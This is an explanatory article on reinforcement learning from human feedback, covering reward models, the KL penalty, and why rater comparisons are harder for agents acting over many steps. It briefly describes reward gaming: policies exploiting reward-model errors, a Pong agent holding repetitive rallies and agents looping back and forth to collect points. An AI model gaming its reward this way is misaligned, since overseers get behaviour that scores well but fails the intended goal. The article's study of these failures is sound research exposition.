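# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback is hard when agents act step by step among other agents

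## How human preferences train a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. People compare samples of that behaviour, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to behave in ways that network predicts people will prefer. The method is best known from ChatGPT, but it is older. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to work by two independent groups in 2011. It took its modern form in 2017, in experiments on Atari games and simulated robots.

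RLHF uses human judgments because reward functions are hard to write. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that turns the agent's performance into points, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that rule, and a rule that looks right may have loopholes. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. The rule is even harder to write for a chatbot, since a user may want a funny answer and there is no formula for funny. But people can usually tell which of two jokes is better, and RLHF builds on that ability.

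### States, actions and what they are worth

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the vocabulary of the field with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the situation the agent faces, in this case the room's temperature. An *action* is a single choice, such as turning the heater on or off. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, such as "on below 70°, off otherwise." In modern systems, the policy is a neural network that gives each available action a probability. After each action, the room warms or cools according to its physics, and the agent receives a *reward* of 1 point if the temperature is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, such as an evening of heating, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. Designers often discount later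 rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay, so that a point now counts for more than a point later.

The remaining terms describe the value of a situation or a choice. Suppose the room is at 65° and the thermostat has three moves left. Each move, the room gains 2° if the heater is on and loses 1° if it is off. At 65°, the policy tosses a coin to decide whether to heat. At any other temperature, it heats only if the room is below 70°. Rewards are not discounted.

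If the coin comes up "on", the room goes to 67°, 69° and 71°. The last two are close enough to the target, so the return is 2. If it comes up "off", the room goes to 64°, 66° and 68°, and the return is 1. These returns are the *action values*, written Q(s, a): the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. So Q(65°, on) = 2 and Q(65°, off) = 1. The *state value* V(s) is the return to expect before the choice, averaged over what the policy might do, which for a fair coin is 1.5. The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

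A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Turning the heater on has an advantage of 0.5, and leaving it off has an advantage of −0.5. A learning algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

The first move earns no points, whether the temperature ends up at 67° or 64°. The advantage of heating first comes entirely from the two moves that follow, and it depends on the policy using them sensibly. If the policy left the heater off from the second move onwards, both returns would be 0 and heating first would have no advantage.

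### The pipeline

A chatbot begins as a pretrained language model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Such a model continues text, so it doesn't always answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may add questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if continuing a quiz. Developers therefore first fine-tune it on examples of questions with good answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe Lambert treats as canonical, needed roughly 10,000 of these examples, mostly written by people.

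Next, the model writes two or more replies to the same prompt, and a rater ranks them. InstructGPT's raters worked through about 33,000 prompts and ranked between four and nine replies to each. A ranking of N replies contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so nine replies give 36 comparisons. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) argues that putting two replies in order takes less effort than giving each an exact score, and that people do it more consistently, partly because the other reply serves as a baseline. But the judgment is only relative, and Lambert points out that the preferred reply may still be wrong, just less wrong than the other.

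A *reward model* turns these choices into scores. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a reply y. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. The probability that a rater prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

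The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the first score rises further above the second.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The first reply gives a method and warns against hot water; the second only suggests washing the shirt. A half-trained reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 would choose the first reply. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picks the first reply, this loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and the scores move a little further apart. If the rater picks the second, the loss is about 1.31, and the correction moves the scores closer together and is nearly three times as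 strong. Over many thousands of comparisons, the model learns to predict raters' choices for replies no one has rated.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so 11.2 and 10.2 would fit the rater's choice just as well. Since both replies answer the same prompt, the data also do not determine how a good answer about wine stains should score against a good answer about tax. This does little harm for a chatbot, because the policy has to learn which replies to favour for a given prompt. A second simplification may matter more. The reward model gives each reply a single score that averages over all the raters, and Chaudhari and colleagues warn that the result may not match any actual person's preferences.

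In the last stage the chatbot is the policy. It writes replies to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring replies more likely. Left unchecked, this goes wrong. Raters have seen only a tiny fraction of the replies a model could write, and outside that fraction the reward model's scores may be badly off, so a policy that chases them hard enough is likely to find text that scores well and reads terribly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

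maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

E is the average over the policy's own replies. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Suppose the starting model in the wine-stain example could give only those two replies, each half the time, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2. With β at 1, the best policy gives the first reply 73% of the time. With β at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and with β at 0.1 it almost never gives the second reply. Nearly eliminating the second reply is fine if the reward model is right about the two replies, and the penalty is there for cases in which it is wrong.

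Besides RLHF, chatbots now go through other stages of training, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### A whole reply as a single action

In chatbot training, the prompt is usually the state and the whole reply is the action. The episode then ends, so there is hardly any trajectory. Lambert compares this setup with standard reinforcement learning roughly as follows.

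| | Standard reinforcement learning | RLHF for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | A random network that learns from scratch | A pretrained language model |
| Source of reward | A reward function in the environment | A model of human preferences |
| Action | One move | A complete reply of many tokens |
| What the action changes | The next state | Typically nothing: the next prompt comes from a dataset |
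| What earns a reward | Often each step | Usually the reply as a whole, without discounting |
| Length of an episode | Many steps | Often one step |

Researchers call a one-step problem like this a *bandit* problem, after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine on which each pull is independent of the last. The quantities from the thermostat example become simpler here. No later rewards follow the reply, so its action value Q(x, y) is just its score r(x, y). The state value V(x) is the average score of the replies the policy would write to that prompt, and the advantage is the reply's score minus that average. The advantage is also easy to estimate, commonly by sampling several replies to the same prompt and subtracting from each score the mean of the others. For example, if four replies score 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, the mean of the last three is about 0.13, so the first has an estimated advantage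 of about 1.07. Lambert remarks that taking several samples from the same starting point is very natural with text and less so with a robot. A prompt can be rerun at will, but a robot that has knocked over the glass is no longer in the state it started from.

When a rater prefers one reply to another, the comparison gives direct evidence about the quantity the algorithm needs, because developers have set up the problem so that nothing follows the reply.

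Chaudhari and colleagues use a finer-grained description, in which each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The model then makes hundreds of choices per reply, each from a vocabulary of perhaps 32,000 tokens. This looks more like a game or a robot task, but it differs in two ways. First, the result of each action is certain, because the chosen token is added to the text and nothing outside the text responds. Second, people still judge the reply only once, at the end, since they are unlikely to rate half a sentence. The algorithm therefore has to work out which tokens deserve the credit for a good reply, a problem known as *credit assignment*. Some algorithms train a second network to estimate a separate advantage for every token. Others give every token in the reply the same advantage, which is crude but works well enough to be widely used.

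### What the rater compares

Raters usually choose between two replies to the same conversation. Popular accounts sometimes describe them as choosing between two whole conversations. In an interface that Anthropic used in its early work on the chatbot Claude, which Lambert reproduces, the rater talks with the model until it offers two possible next replies, then picks one. Normally the rater gives a preference only on the final reply of a conversation. Sometimes the rater chooses at every turn, and the conversation usually continues from the chosen reply. Developers can then split the conversation into several training examples, each with the earlier turns as its prompt. The same interface also let raters grade the conversation as a whole, but this was optional. Some methods do learn from comparisons of whole conversations, but they are the exception.

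The distinction matters because a reply in a chat also affects what happens next. Suppose one reply answers a vague question at once and the other asks the user what they meant. The value of the second depends on what the user says next and how the model responds, and the rater sees neither. The rater has to guess, and a rater who dislikes guessing will probably favour the reply that already contains an answer. Treating the reply as the end of the episode is therefore a simplification even in chat, though a mild one. It matters more as language models take on work in which they run code, browse the web and call other software. Lambert notes that these actions are separate decisions made in sequence, with different long-term consequences.

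In the ordinary case, however, the simplification works well, because a reply is a finished text and the rater can read all of it, along with the question and any earlier conversation. The rater may still miss a false claim or be swayed by a confident tone, and two raters may want different things. But to judge a recipe or a summary, a rater does not have to predict what the model will do next.

A single action is harder to judge than a chatbot's reply because its value depends largely on what happens next. The action might be a move in a game, a small turn of a robot's wrist, or one agent's decision to wait while its teammates go ahead. Kaufmann and colleagues count preferences between two actions in the same state among the original forms of preference-based learning, which was in use years before anyone applied it to chatbots. But even a clear video of the wrist turning leaves out most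 of what made the turn good or bad.

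## What changes when the agent acts in an environment

When a robot turns its wrist, the glass in its hand tips, and every later choice starts from a tipped glass. A chatbot's reply has no such consequence in training. Lambert writes the probability of a trajectory τ as a product:

p(τ) = ρ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Here ρ is the probability of the starting state, each π is the policy's probability of choosing an action, and each p on the right is the probability that the environment then moves to a particular next state. For a single chatbot reply, the product stops after the first π. Human feedback is harder to use outside chat mostly because of the factors after that first π.

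### Restoring the start

When a rater compares two replies to the same prompt, any difference between them comes from the model. With robots and games, this is true only if both attempts begin in the same state. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), whose experiments gave RLHF its modern form, Christiano, Leike and colleagues did not assume they could reset an agent to any state they chose. They therefore had raters compare video clips that generally began in different states, which they note makes the answers harder to interpret.

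The reason is easy to see from the quantities in the thermostat example. An action's value is the value of the state plus the action's advantage, so the difference between two attempts is

Q(s₁, a₁) − Q(s₂, a₂) = [V(s₁) − V(s₂)] + [A(s₁, a₁) − A(s₂, a₂)]

If both attempts start in the same state, the first bracket is zero and only the actions matter. Otherwise the first bracket can outweigh the second. Suppose the thermostat has three moves left and the same policy as before. In one run the room starts at 62° and the thermostat turns the heater on. The room goes to 64°, 66° and 68°, for a return of 1, the best possible from that state. In another run the room starts at 68° and the thermostat leaves the heater off. The room goes to 67°, 69° and 71°, for a return of 2, although heating would have earned 3. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with these returns as scores, 73 in 100 will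 prefer the second run, even though it contains the mistake.

A reward model can still learn from clips that start in different states. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues scores every step in a clip and predicts the rater's choice from the totals, so with enough comparisons it can learn that 68° is a better state to be in. Their agents learned most of the tasks they tried. But some of the raters' effort then goes into distinguishing good situations from bad ones instead of judging the agent's actions, which was the aim.

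Simulated environments are easy to reset, but the people interacting with them are not. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) trained agents to carry out a person's requests in a simulated 3D world. To let an agent practise on a recorded request, the team rebuilt the original room exactly and replayed the person's behaviour step by step while the agent acted freely. If the agent asked which cup to fetch, the recording could not answer, so this set-up could not easily teach the agent to hold a conversation.

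### Comparing runs that drift apart

Suppose an environment can be reset perfectly, and two runs of the same policy have a 5% chance of choosing differently at each step. After 50 steps, the chance that the runs are still identical is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Once the runs differ, the two agents face different situations and may be solving different problems. Two replies to the same prompt, by contrast, answer the same question even if they differ from the first word.

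The Interactive Agents Team faced an extreme form of this. Its episodes lasted five minutes, and the human player was often free to invent the tasks, so each episode had its own room, conversation and goals. The team calls comparing two episodes an "apples vs. oranges" problem. It considered fixing the initial conditions and asking the person to attempt the same interaction twice, but noted that conditions are hard to control in settings such as robotics and that long interactions diverge even from a shared start. It therefore had raters mark moments of progress or error within a single episode.

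The team bases its argument on experience with its own data, and the argument applies most strongly to open-ended play. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly find the difficulty in environments where the starting conditions, or even the task, vary from one episode to the next. Where the task is fixed, comparisons can work well. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds, all from the same task, and left out any pair that raters marked as incomparable. Short clips have less time to diverge, but they also show less of what an action led to.

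### Effects that come later

Lambert's second teaching example is CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart runs along a track with a pole hinged on top. At each step the agent pushes the cart left or right, and it earns a point if the pole is still within 12° of vertical and the cart is still on the track. A push that starts a fall earns the same point as a push that prevents one, because the pole takes several more steps to pass 12°. A rater also can't tell from a still picture which push was right, because that depends on how fast the cart and pole are moving as well as where they are.

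A person has to judge a push mostly by what it changes afterwards, unlike a finished reply. They may also be unable to see part of the action. The standard versions of the robot tasks used by Christiano and colleagues penalize large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. The researchers removed this penalty because a person watching the robot can't see torques, and so can't be expected to have a preference about them.

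### Starting without any skill

A pretrained language model writes readable sentences before anyone gives it feedback, so raters can compare its outputs from the start, but a controller with random weights gives them very little to compare. Christiano and colleagues drew their first comparisons from an untrained policy of this kind. When a simulated robot twitches and falls over in both clips, the two scores are nearly equal and a forced choice is nearly random. Marking the clips as equal is more useful because the reward model can learn that they are worth the same, but Christiano and colleagues add that this helps only if ties are not too common. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a stranger early comparison, in which one clip is very bad and the other has nothing to do with the task.

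Errors at this stage can also last, because a policy that learns from a reward model trained on almost no data may learn bad behavior and never unlearn it. To reduce that risk in the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for 200 passes over the first comparisons before the policy began to learn.

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) argue that developers need samples of varied and reasonably good behaviour if they want to learn the whole reward function before training the policy, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Without an existing dataset, finding those samples is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. Pretraining largely spares chatbot developers this work.

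Wang and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps track of every reward function that fits a person's answers so far, and asks for another answer only when those functions disagree about a new trajectory. They prove that the algorithm needs no more interaction with the environment than ordinary reinforcement learning. This suggests that preferences are not a fundamentally worse signal than rewards.

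But the proof requires raters to compare each uncertain trajectory many times with one fixed trajectory from a random policy. The proven upper limit on the number of questions grows with 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the range of possible score differences. For a one-step episode worth at most 1 point, 1/α² is about 26. For ten such steps, it is about 485 million. This is a worst-case limit, and real training may need far fewer questions, but it reflects a practical difficulty. Once an agent is much better than random, every rater prefers it, and unanimous votes provide very little information about how much better it is.

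### Thousands of decisions

For a chatbot, one judgment covers a whole reply. A robot arm that receives 20 commands a second would receive 6,000 in a five-minute episode. Christiano and colleagues' raters averaged three to five seconds per comparison. At four seconds each, judging every command would take 6 hours and 40 minutes.

Training also needs far more than one episode. Christiano and colleagues used about 4 million frames of play to teach an agent to stay level with the other cars in Enduro, a racing game. If the agent chose an action every fourth frame, a common setting for Atari games, it made about a million choices. Judging them all, at about four seconds each, would take about 1,100 hours. The researchers instead used about 1,300 comparisons, which would take less than an hour and a half at that speed.

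The reward model scores everything that nobody looked at. But it has to infer from a preference between two clips which moments in them mattered, so the saving in human time brings back the problem of credit assignment. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which feedback on single steps is much easier to learn from but often impractical or tedious to give. Wang and colleagues point out that human feedback can also delay training, which has to stop and wait at each iteration if a person must answer a question about every sample.

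### Where a reward model can be trusted

As with chatbots, a reward model's scores are unreliable for behaviour far from what raters have seen. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited data from the original policy would not fix this, because if the network cannot represent people's preferences exactly, the best fit depends on how the data are distributed.

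For example, suppose people's true score for a robot arm moving at speed v is v − v²/10, which peaks at 5 and falls back to 0 at 10, and the reward model is linear. Fitted by least squares to speeds spread evenly between 0 and 2, the model is about 0.07 + 0.8v. It is very accurate in that range, but it predicts a score of about 8 at speed 10, where the true score is 0. More data from the same range won't help, but data between 4 and 6 would, because the best line there is flat and the policy would gain no reward by speeding up further.

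The usual remedy is therefore to keep collecting preferences as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes this cycle for language models. The latest policy writes new replies, the reward model trains on new preferences about those replies, and the policy trains again. Repeated collection can be expensive, and *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) calls it often intractable for human annotators. That paper proposes adapting the old reward model to the new replies instead.

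The shift is larger in an environment. A chatbot's prompts stay the same while its replies change, but a game-playing agent that improves also reaches new levels, so its situations change along with its actions. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the resulting reward model captured only part of the goal. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score them, and it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

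When Christiano and colleagues spread the questions through training, they asked them at a rate inversely proportional to the time elapsed, so each doubling of training time brought roughly the same number of new answers. This gives the reward model a good start while leaving some questions for later behaviour. Those later questions need to be about what the current policy does because, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, answers about situations it will never reach are wasted. They also cite evidence that a reward model trained alongside one policy may not work for a new policy that starts from scratch. So developers can't rely on collecting human feedback once and reusing the reward model indefinitely.

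The chatbot developers' other safeguard, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is useful only if that model already behaves reasonably well, and an untrained controller doesn't. The Interactive Agents Team's agents had first learned by imitating people, so the team could use a similar safeguard, which was to continue the imitation training alongside the reinforcement learning.

### Language models that use tools

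Several of these differences now separate a language model that only talks from one that works on a computer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of long professional tasks in which an agent has to carry information between applications, files and messages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 takes an average of 318.4 steps per task. A person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). Even at four seconds a step, a rater would need 21 minutes to judge a single run. The rater also can't tell from a click on "Save" alone whether it was right, because that depends on which file was open and what the agent needed later.

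Resets are possible here, but someone has to build them. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark start from a snapshot of a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. Restoring the snapshot restores the files, open programs and window layout. OSWorld 2.0 also uses mocked websites, and a language model can play the user. The starting state is harder to restore outside such a sandbox. *OpenWebRL* (2026) trains agents on live websites, where layouts change, pop-ups appear and pages load differently from one visit to the next. *Weblica* (2026) stores real pages for training, which makes them more stable, but acknowledges that they are static and give only a partial view of the live site. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) goes further by automatically rebuilding working websites, 244 so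 far.

In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a complete phone reset takes several minutes, so the researchers usually just return the phone to its home screen and accept that changed files may carry over into the next episode. Even a complete reset can't undo changes outside the phone, such as a published social media post.

Most of the six differences are matters of degree. Episodes can vary in length, runs in how alike they are, and starting policies in capability, and every reward model gets less reliable as behaviour moves away from its data. A computer-use agent starts from a pretrained model, as a chatbot does, but makes a long chain of decisions, as a robot does. The difference is sharper when something outside the agent responds to what it does. If the response comes from a real person or a physical object, it may be impossible to go back and try the other option. The typical cases compare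 as follows.

| | Chatbot reply | Multi-turn dialogue | Computer-use agent | Robot | Multiplayer game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the start be restored? | Yes, by rerunning the prompt | The text can, a live user's state of mind can't | Yes in a sandbox, often not on live services | Only roughly, and with effort | The game can, live players can't |
| Are two attempts comparable? | Usually: both answer one prompt | Less so with each turn | Often in their end result, less in their steps | For short, fixed tasks | Less so as players' choices diverge |
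| Can a rater judge the action by itself? | Mostly | Partly: the user's next turn matters | Rarely for one click | Rarely for one motor command | Rarely: it also depends on the other players |
| Skill before feedback | High, from pretraining | High, from pretraining | Considerable, from pretraining | None, unless it first imitates people or learns from other data | None, unless it first imitates people or learns from other data |
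| Decisions per episode | One, if the reply counts as one action | A few to dozens | Dozens to hundreds | Often thousands | Often thousands |
| What moves away from the reward model's data? | The replies | The replies and the conversations they lead to | The actions and the screens they lead to | The movements and the physical situations they lead to | The agent's play, the situations it leads to and the other players' behaviour |

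## What a rater must know to judge one action

Suppose a rater must choose between two actions an agent could take in the same state. Action A loses a point but leads to a state from which the agent can earn 10 more. Action B loses nothing and leads to a state from which it can earn 2. A rater who counts only the points on the screen will choose B, and one who thinks about what comes next will choose A. Both answers are valid because "which action is better?" has more than one meaning. But developers have to assume one meaning when they fit a reward model, and they will misread any rater who had a different one in mind.

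### Three ways to score a clip

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't specify what its scores measure. A clip might run from state s₀ to state s_T, with rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_T along the way.

The usual choice, and the one Christiano and colleagues made, is the *partial return*, which adds up the rewards inside the clip:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed *regret* instead. Regret measures how much return an action gives up compared with the best available action:

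regret of one action = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

The regret of a clip is the sum over its actions, and the model assumes that raters tend to prefer the clip with less of it. The stars mean that these values assume the best possible play from then on, whatever the agent's current policy would do. Regret is therefore the advantage with its sign reversed, measured against optimal play. The best action in any state has a regret of 0, and every worse action has a positive regret. If the environment leaves nothing to chance, the sum simplifies to

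regret = V*(s₀) − [r₁ + … + r_T + V*(s_T)]

This is what the starting state was worth, minus what the agent collected and what it still stood to gain at the end.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue for a third score, the *bootstrapped return*:

bootstrapped return = r₁ + … + r_T + V(s_T)

This V has no star. It is the rater's own estimate of what will follow, and it may be wrong.

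For actions A and B, the scores come out as follows.

| Score | A | B | Chance that the rater picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | 0 | σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 7 | σ(7) ≈ 0.999 |
| Bootstrapped return | 9 | 2 | σ(7) ≈ 0.999 |
| Bootstrapped return, if the rater thinks A leads to a state worth 1 | 0 | 2 | σ(−2) ≈ 0.12 |

Under partial return, the rater favours B with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. Under regret and bootstrapped return, the rater almost always favours A. The best play from the starting state is worth 9 (lose 1, then move to a state worth 10). A matches that value, while B falls short by 7. But a rater who has the same goal and reasons the same way, but underrates the state that A leads to, will choose A only 12% of the time.

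Regret and bootstrapped return agree about A and B because both actions start from the same state, so that state's value cancels. They can disagree when the starting states differ. In the earlier thermostat example, raters who went by the return mostly preferred the run with the mistake, because it started at a better temperature. Bootstrapped return gives the same result, since both runs end the episode and leave no future return to estimate. But the run with the mistake has a regret of 1 and the other has a regret of 0, so a rater who goes by regret prefers the second with a probability of 0.73.

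Luck can also make the scores differ. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth half a point on average, so it is the right choice, but it would be the wrong one if the prize were 9. In both cases, a rater who always picks the better outcome ranks a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, so a developer can't learn from those rankings whether the agent should gamble. A rater who goes by regret gives the gamble the same score whether it won or lost. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how they are trained and how the question is asked.

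### One action is mostly a forecast

The shorter the clip, the more a rater's answer depends on events outside it. Suppose an agent has to walk to a goal ten steps away and loses a point with each step. In one run, it walks straight there. In another, it first takes a step back, so it needs twelve steps. A rater who watches both runs to the end can compare −10 with −12 without forecasting anything. If the clips show only the first ten steps or fewer, the agent has lost the same number of points in both, and the 2-point difference comes entirely from how far it still has to walk. If the clips show only the first step, the rater sees the agent lose one point in each and has to work out in which run it is now better placed.

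An action that wins the game is easier to judge, because the rater needs to know only its immediate reward. But most actions in a long episode don't end it, and many earn no immediate reward or the same small penalty as the alternatives.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, express the problem as an error bound. SP3O is an algorithm that trains a policy directly from comparisons of short segments, without a reward model. Its model of the rater adds the rewards seen before the final action to an estimate of that action's value, and the estimate can be off by up to ν. If raters can watch N time steps in total, divided into segments of L steps, the error in estimating how good the policy is stays, with probability 1 − δ, below

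(1 / (1 − γ)) · √(L · ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

Here γ is the discount factor, and the second term is the rater's forecasting error. With γ at 0.99, a segment has to be 70 steps long before discounting halves that error. If the segment is only one step long, there are no earlier rewards to add, so the entire score is the rater's estimate, and its error is undiscounted.

The first term increases with segment length because raters can judge fewer long segments in the same viewing time. Assmus and colleagues therefore expect an intermediate length to work best. In simulations of a running robot, the best length increased as they allowed more viewing time, which fits the formula. But a program generated all the preferences from the true rewards, and its "forecast" was what actually happened in the rest of the run. The simulations therefore don't show how large a person's error would be, or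 whether it would be the same for short and long segments.

### What people seem to go by

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between partial return and regret with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, the car starts out about to crash and escapes with a scrape. The second car has the lower partial return because it loses points for the scrape, but it did the best it could, while the first is about to crash. Knox and colleagues expect most readers to prefer the second clip, as the regret model predicts.

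To test this on real preferences, they recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants learned a delivery game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 for each move depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The instructions presented the points as dollars. After driving the van themselves, participants each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

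The regret model predicted these preferences better. Its average loss on answers held out from fitting was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. A loss of 0.57 corresponds roughly to giving the rater's actual answer a probability of 57%, and a loss of 0.62 to giving it 54%. So the improvement was modest, and much of what people chose remained unexplained. In a more direct test, using only pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3.

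The choice of model also affected what an agent learned. With roughly 18 to 90 answers to train on, reward functions fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with the partial return model. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The comparison somewhat favored partial return, since the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences solely to help it. They did so because without that batch it produced worse driving than choosing moves at random.

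Unlike most raters, these participants knew the rules, the point values and the map, although the researchers had made the best route hard to work out from most positions. The results are good evidence that people look beyond the points scored in a clip, but a rater watching a robot turn its wrist may have a much vaguer idea of what the movement will lead to.

### Separating what raters want from what they believe

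Marklund and Van Roy consider raters with wrong expectations. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly but wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The person therefore prefers to see the robot move left, away from the treasure. If a developer assumes that people prefer moves with less regret, and calculates regret with the true map, the developer can explain this preference only by concluding that the person likes the left edge. A robot trained on the fitted reward function will then go there.

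The bootstrapped-return model fits two functions to the preferences, a reward function for what the person wants and a value function for what the person expects. The value function can account for the mistake, so the left edge can have a high value without earning any reward. The developer then discards the value function and trains the robot in the real environment with the reward function. Similarly, a chess player who only wants to win may prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen.

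Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated raters on a five-by-five grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one believed it could pass through walls. Each compared short trajectories, and the method recovered almost the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to be reasonably accurate, which is a large number for 25 squares. Learning was slower when the raters' expectations weighed more heavily in their choices. It was faster when both trajectories ended in the same state, because the expected future then cancelled out.

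This remedy is mostly unavailable for single actions. Two actions worth comparing usually lead to different states, so the expected values of those states don't cancel. If every clip shows one action with a predictable result, the comparisons reveal only the sum of the action's reward and the next state's value. A score of 9 could come from a reward of −1 and a next state worth 10, or from a reward of 9 and a next state worth 0. Marklund and Van Roy's proof relies on preferences between trajectories of every length, which would distinguish these cases.

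If raters judge by regret and have mistaken beliefs about the environment, none of the three models is guaranteed to recover what they want. The bootstrapped return helps with mistaken raters only if they choose by bootstrapped return.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most developers still fit preferences with the partial-return formula. If raters judge by regret instead, the formula will still fit their answers well, but the fitted scores will be advantages, not rewards. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens when a developer then trains an agent to maximize its total score.

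With exact advantages, the mistake is harmless. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so an agent gets the highest total score by always choosing the best action. In the opening example, A scores 0 and B scores −7, so the agent learns to take A. It may learn faster than it would from the true rewards, because each action's score already includes its long-term value. Agents in simulated grid worlds did learn faster this way.

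Comparisons show only the differences between scores, so comparing clips of equal length doesn't ensure that the best action scores exactly 0. This does little harm for a chatbot, but it matters when an agent can choose how long to keep going.

Suppose an agent loses a point for each step it takes on the way to a goal. A step forward has an advantage of 0, and a step back has an advantage of −2, because it wastes a point and adds another step to walk. If the fitted scores are all 1.5 too high, a step forward earns 1.5 and a step back loses only 0.5. The agent can then gain a point every two steps by walking back and forth, so it never finishes. If the scores are too low, every action loses points, and an agent whose job is to keep going will look for a way to end the episode.

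Knox and colleagues predicted that the outcome would depend on whether the agent could gain points by returning to a state it had already visited. They checked this in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds, all with computer-generated preferences. In 75 runs, treating the advantages as rewards performed differently from taking the highest-scoring action in each state. They had correctly predicted the better method in 73 of these.

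A developer can reduce the problem by adding zero-reward steps to the end of finished episodes and including those steps in the clips that raters compare. This gives the scores a fixed zero point. In the experiments, it moved the best action's score closer to 0, though not all the way. The developer could also subtract the best action's score in each state, but that would distort the goal if the raters were actually judging by partial return. If the developer is confident that the scores are advantages, the simplest solution is to have the agent take the highest-scoring action, without summing scores across steps.

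Chatbot training already does something close to this. Knox and colleagues point out that treating each reply as the end of the episode makes sense even when the conversation continues, if the raters' preferences express advantages, because an advantage already includes the effect on later turns. Only the interpretation of the code would change. This is an attractive explanation of why the method works, but it requires raters to have thought about the later turns, and the paper doesn't test whether they do.

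### Teaching raters what to judge

If developers can't be sure which score people have in mind, they can try to influence it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways to do this in a similar delivery game. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret on screen, taught people to calculate one of them, or changed only the wording of the question. All participants learned the game's true point values, and control groups judged clips without any of the three interventions.

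| Intervention | People per group | Moved answers towards partial return? | Moved answers towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people in one game, then asking about another | 10 | Yes | No |
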